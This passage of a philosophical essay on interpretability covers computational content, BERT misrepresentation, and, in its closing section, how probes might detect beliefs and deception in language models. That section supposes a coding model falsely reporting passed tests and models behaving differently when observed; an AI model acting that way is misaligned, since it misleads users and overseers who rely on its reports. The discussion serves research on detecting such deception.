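Shagrir also considers a case in which function and content conflict. M and H both represent oranges and L represents apples, but the arm moves only if the output is H. He says we need the OR description to explain how the device sorts fruit, although the function of moving the arm favours AND. He thinks that if function and content never conflicted, we would have learned what content consists in, not that computation can do without it.

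The fruit example is convincing, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Shagrir's. The description in terms of content explains the sorting, and the other description explains the arm. We need content here because we described the capacity to be explained, sorting apples from oranges, in terms of content. The example doesn't show that we need content to explain capacities described in other ways.

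### The same ambiguity in a network

A neural network can contain Shagrir's gate. Suppose each of two inputs is 0, 1 or 2, for low, medium and high, and three neurons together compute

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(s-3),\qquad s=x_1+x_2$$

If both inputs are 0, *z* is 0. If both are 2, the three neurons have the values 4, 3 and 1, so *z* is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. In every other case *z* is 1. The example is invented, but training could produce neurons like these. A researcher who looked only at the neurons couldn't say whether they compute AND or OR.

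In a network, however, we can also look at the components that read *z*. A later neuron that computes ReLU(*z* − 1) is active only if both inputs are 2. It treats 0 and 1 alike, so the circuit that contains it computes AND. Two later neurons that together compute ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(*z* − 1) give 1 unless both inputs are 0, so their circuit computes OR. If the network has both kinds of reader, it uses *z* for both functions, and we need each description to explain a different part of its behaviour. We don't have to know what *z* represents in any of these cases.

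The case is less clear if the network uses all three values. Suppose each input grades a restaurant review as bad (0), mixed (1) or good (2), and the network adds *z* to the logit of "yes" when someone asks whether the restaurant is worth a visit. We could interpret *z* as representing that both reviews are good, or that at least one of them is not bad. A value of 1 counts as false on the first interpretation and as true on the second. But "yes" becomes more likely both when *z* goes from 0 to 1 and when it goes from 1 to 2, and each interpretation captures only one of these changes. A description with all three values is more accurate than either interpretation, as Coelho Mollo would expect.

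It would also be hard to choose an interpretation by first finding out what a value of 1 represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a state's content depends on which algorithm it helps to implement, because the algorithm determines how we divide the system into variables. If they are right, we can't use the content to select the algorithm without arguing in a circle. Shagrir could say that the content comes from somewhere else, such as the way people use the answers. For example, a website might recommend a restaurant only if *z* is 2. But the website's rule would then settle the grouping in the same way a later neuron would. Shagrir accepts in *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018) that if the states have no content at all, what the system computes is "truly" indeterminate.

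The indeterminacy argument therefore gives interpretability researchers only a modest reason to care about content, because they can trace every component that reads a state, while philosophers discussing an isolated gate cannot. Explaining mistakes gives researchers a better reason.

### When a model misreads its input

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding considers BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose researchers have trained it further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that BERT treated the noun "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes". Harding offers this as an illustration of what such explanations claim, not as a finding about BERT.

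To evaluate the explanation, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word as a verb. Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, such as a word's part of speech:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input.

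Researchers can test the first condition by training a probe to read the property from the activations. If *Z* is the part of speech and *h* the activation, the information that one carries about the other is

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is our uncertainty about the part of speech before we see the activation, and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty. If nouns and verbs are equally common, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so if a probe's average error is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the part of speech.

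The second condition requires an intervention. Harding would remove the information about part of speech, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and see whether the model's judgements get worse. Nobody knows how BERT's later layers extract this information, so she proposes removing it for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers. A plausible probe might be one that is linear and no larger than necessary. Researchers who restrict alignment maps face a similar choice. The intervention also has to avoid removing other information by accident, since one activation can carry both a noun's number and the structure of the whole sentence.

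Neither test shows whether a particular activation is correct. Harding measures the information in a single activation by how certain a probe's prediction is, whether or not the prediction is true. The measure is the same whether the probe gives "waltzes" a 99% probability of being a verb or a 99% probability of being a noun. To say that BERT misrepresented the word, we need a further reason to think that its activation was supposed to match the word's real part of speech.

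The causal facts alone don't seem to settle whether a state misrepresents a word. Suppose that verbs usually produce a certain state in BERT, that the noun "waltzes" also produces it in one sentence, and that later layers then cause the model to reject the sentence as having one verb too many. We could say that the state represents the word as a verb, which is false, or as *either a verb or a noun that looks like one*, which is true. On the second description, BERT represented the word correctly, and the mistake happened later, when other layers treated all such words as verbs. Both descriptions fit the same causes and effects. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

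Harding gets a standard of correctness from the task, which she defines as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Processing "waltzes" as a verb leads to a bad judgement about the sentence, and the representation is incorrect because the later layers do badly at the task. This gives us a reason to reject the disjunctive content, since grouping such nouns with verbs doesn't help with judging grammar.

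The standard is then only as definite as the task. Suppose a model trained to continue text from the web completes "Swallowed chewing gum stays in your stomach for" with "seven years". This may be a good answer if the task is to predict what people write, but it is a bad one if the task is to give medical information, because the gum passes through in days. The model's internal states are the same whichever task we have in mind.

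We might look for the task in the network's history, as Nicholas Shea does when he ties correctness to behaviour that learning or selection has stabilised. The standard would then depend on how the network came to be, which researchers can't infer from the causal roles its states now have. But a language model's history can suggest several tasks. Harding notes that developers train models in stages with different objectives, and that people then use them for tasks that none of the stages was designed for. She stipulates the task, which is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know why a model fails a particular test.

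*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a general account of representation should not be relative to a task in this way, and drops the condition about misrepresentation, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. That seems right about individual outputs. If BERT mistook a noun for a verb in a sentence that was ungrammatical for some other reason, it would still correctly judge the sentence ungrammatical, and Harding allows for such cases. But the objection doesn't help someone who says that BERT misread "waltzes", since "misread" already implies a standard of correctness.

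Content is supposed to explain success as well. Tracing BERT's activations to its output explains why it classifies a new sentence as "grammatical", but not why that answer is right. To explain that, we have to add that the activations vary with the words' parts of speech, and that whether a sentence is grammatical depends on those parts of speech. The explanation has to mention something outside the network. It is less obvious that it has to mention content, because a reliable correlation between the activations and the parts of speech might be enough.

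### Explaining without content

In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stephen Stich proposed a syntactic theory of mind, which classifies mental states by their syntactic types and explains behaviour by the causal relations between those types. The theory makes no reference to content. Part of his case was that we can't always say what someone's state represents. He described an elderly woman, Mrs. T, who had lost most of her memory. She would still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but she could not say what an assassination was or whether McKinley was dead, so it is unclear whether she believed he had been assassinated. A psychologist who sorts states by syntactic type could still study how the state behind her answer interacted with others, without deciding whether she did.

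Stich's approach would suit states that have no good description in English, such as the counter that Smith imagined inside a language model. It would also cover most of what happens when BERT processes "waltzes". If we call the state V, we can say that "danced" and "waltzes" both produce V, that two V states in a simple sentence lead to rejection, and that replacing the second V state should lead to acceptance. We can test these claims without mentioning verbs. But we still could not say what the sentences that BERT gets wrong have in common, because they share a mismatch between V and the words' real part of speech.

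Frances Egan keeps content but takes it out of the theory. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she says that a state of the same kind could have had a different content or none. Her *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* nevertheless treats the vehicles as real. As Mace and Roskies describe her view in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, the theory proper picks out the vehicles among a system's physical states and specifies the mathematical function they compute. Scientists then add an "intentional gloss", which relates the computation to things in the world. The gloss connects the theory to the capacity scientists set out to explain and directs attention to the causes that matter for their purposes, but Egan thinks it describes no further fact about the system.

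The line-breaking mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits this scheme well. Its vehicles are points on curves in the residual stream. Mathematically, an attention head rotates one curve so that each point matches a slightly later point on another. The gloss is that the first curve represents the number of characters in a line. The mathematics would be the same if the curves tracked beads on a string. Egan counts this as an advantage because a theory should still hold in environments where the gloss that helped scientists construct it does not apply.

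Mace and Roskies object that scientists can't find the vehicles without assigning content first. The brain contains a jumble of signals, and experimenters pick out a vehicle by looking for activity that correlates with something they take it to represent. They then revise the vehicle, the content and the supposed function together. A researcher might start with the firing rate of one cell and end up with the timing of spikes across a population. Mace and Roskies argue that if content does so much to determine what counts as a vehicle, calling it an addition to the theory is just a verbal manoeuvre. They expect Egan's position to collapse, either into realism about content or into pragmatism about vehicles too.

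Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that the stimuli and actions experimenters look at help determine content but aren't themselves content. A guess about content can also guide scientists to a discovery without being part of what they discover. A scientist might first suppose that certain cells represent edges, find out exactly what they respond to, and then revise the description.

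This seems right about the character-count curve. To find it, the researchers had to count the characters in the text, but they didn't have to assume that the model represented that count. Content helped them decide what to count, but the evidence for the curve is correlations and the effects of interventions.

Egan's view has more trouble with Shagrir's gate, because AND and OR are different mathematical functions of the same voltages. If the gloss determines which one the gate computes, it affects the theory proper. Egan could avoid this by assigning the gate the function with three values. The philosopher Mohan Matthen raises a different objection in *Representationalism Defended*. He welcomes Egan's distinction between mathematical content and content about the world, but denies that content about the world is only a gloss. He thinks the relation between the two shows how a perceiver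 is related to the environment.

Mistakes are the harder test of both Stich's and Egan's views. In purely mathematical terms, BERT never misreads anything. It computes a function whose value for one sentence is "ungrammatical". A programmer repairing the model may find that a certain number is too high when it processes "waltzes". "Too high" assumes a standard, but the standard could be the correct answers for the whole task rather than what that one state represents. Researchers could therefore find and correct many mistakes without saying what the internal states represent, but they could not distinguish a model that misread a word from one that read it correctly and then applied a bad rule. This loss may not matter much for grammar, but it matters a great deal if we want to know whether a model that said something false was mistaken or lying.

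### Looking for beliefs and deception

Suppose a coding model reports that all its tests passed when one failed. If its internal states represent that the tests passed, the report is an honest mistake. If they represent that one failed, and the model gives the false report to mislead the user, the report is deceptive. The words are the same in both cases, and we can't even state the difference without saying what the model's states represent.

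In 2025, David Chalmers proposed propositional interpretability, a research programme for questions of this kind. It aims to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that a test failed or wanting the user to be satisfied. One of the main challenges he set was "thought logging", which means recording a system's attitudes as they change over time.

A log of a model's beliefs would need more than a list of features. A direction that represents tests and another that represents failure don't together represent the proposition that *this* test failed, rather than another. The model has to bind them, as LLaMA binds Alice to France. Representing a complete proposition still isn't the same as believing it, since a model could represent that a test failed because it believes it, fears it or is writing a story in which it happens. Whether a state is a belief or a supposition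 depends largely on what the system does with it, so the log would have to sort states by both content and causal role.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods are too fragile for this purpose. They say that researchers usually find an internal state and check it against a list of features that beliefs are supposed to have. One such list, by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, requires the states to be generally true, cohere with one another, occur across different topics and guide what the system does.

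Researchers usually look for these states with probes, which they train on a model's activations for sentences labelled true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2024 that a probe trained on affirmative sentences could fail when the sentences contained "not". Lennart Bürger and colleagues later concluded that models have two relevant directions, one for truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. A simplified version shows why a probe could go wrong:

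| Sentence | True? | General direction | Direction that depends on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is bigger than the Vatican | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Russia is smaller than Hungary | no | −1 | −1 |
| China is not bigger than the Vatican | no | −1 | 1 |
| Russia is not smaller than Hungary | yes | 1 | −1 |

The two directions agree on the affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those could learn either one. If it learned the second, it would get every negated sentence wrong, and testing it on more affirmative sentences would not reveal these errors.

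Using negated sentences as well fixes this fault, and Friedman and Duede acknowledge that later studies have overcome many of the early difficulties. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, for example, found a direction in large models that carries over between datasets, and altering that direction changes how the model treats a statement. But a probe that has worked on every sentence so far may still be tracking something that usually accompanies truth, such as what most experts believe. This is the disjunction problem again. A detector that responds to what experts believe would be useless for checking whether a model is honest about information that only the model has, such as the result of a test it ran.

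Friedman and Duede worry mainly that a probe can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as a basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent and stop accepting it when she gets home. Like belief, acceptance guides behaviour, covers many subjects and has to be fairly coherent, so a state could meet most of the conditions for belief and still be acceptance. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake.

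Friedman and Duede find a similar problem with intentions. When Claude writes a couplet, it can represent the word for the end of the line before it gets there, but another possible rhyme may continue to influence what it writes. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as a sign that the model isn't committed to the first word the way a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan while keeping a second one open. Both interpretations fit the same internal facts, so we would need to see what the model does in other situations to choose between them.

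They therefore recommend that researchers start with behaviour, varying a model's instructions, prompts, tools and earlier conversation to see how its responses change. Their precedent is work on weakly electric fish, which John Krakauer and colleagues discussed in a 2017 criticism of neuroscience. Experimenters had applied electrical signals to the whole body of these fish to study how they avoid jamming one another's signals. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that whole-body signals resemble communication from other fish, while prey produces much more local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

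The example is better support for combining methods than for putting internal evidence second. The fish's behaviour suggested what to test, but only experiments on the nervous system revealed the filter. Behavioural evidence is also weakest for questions about deception. Friedman and Duede themselves mention that models' descriptions of their own reasoning are often misleading, and that a model may act differently if it detects an observer. A model that always reports success could be consistently dishonest or unable to tell when a test fails.

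Researchers could apply Friedman and Duede's advice to a model's internal states as well as its responses. In the software example, they could vary whether a test fails, whether the user is likely to check, and how much depends on the result. Suppose one state appears whenever a test fails, however the researchers phrase the task, and the model uses it to decide which part of the program to repair. If that state stays the same but the model reports the failure when the user will check and falsely reports success when nobody will, ignorance is a poor explanation of the false reports. If the state is instead missing whenever the report is false, an honest mistake is more likely.
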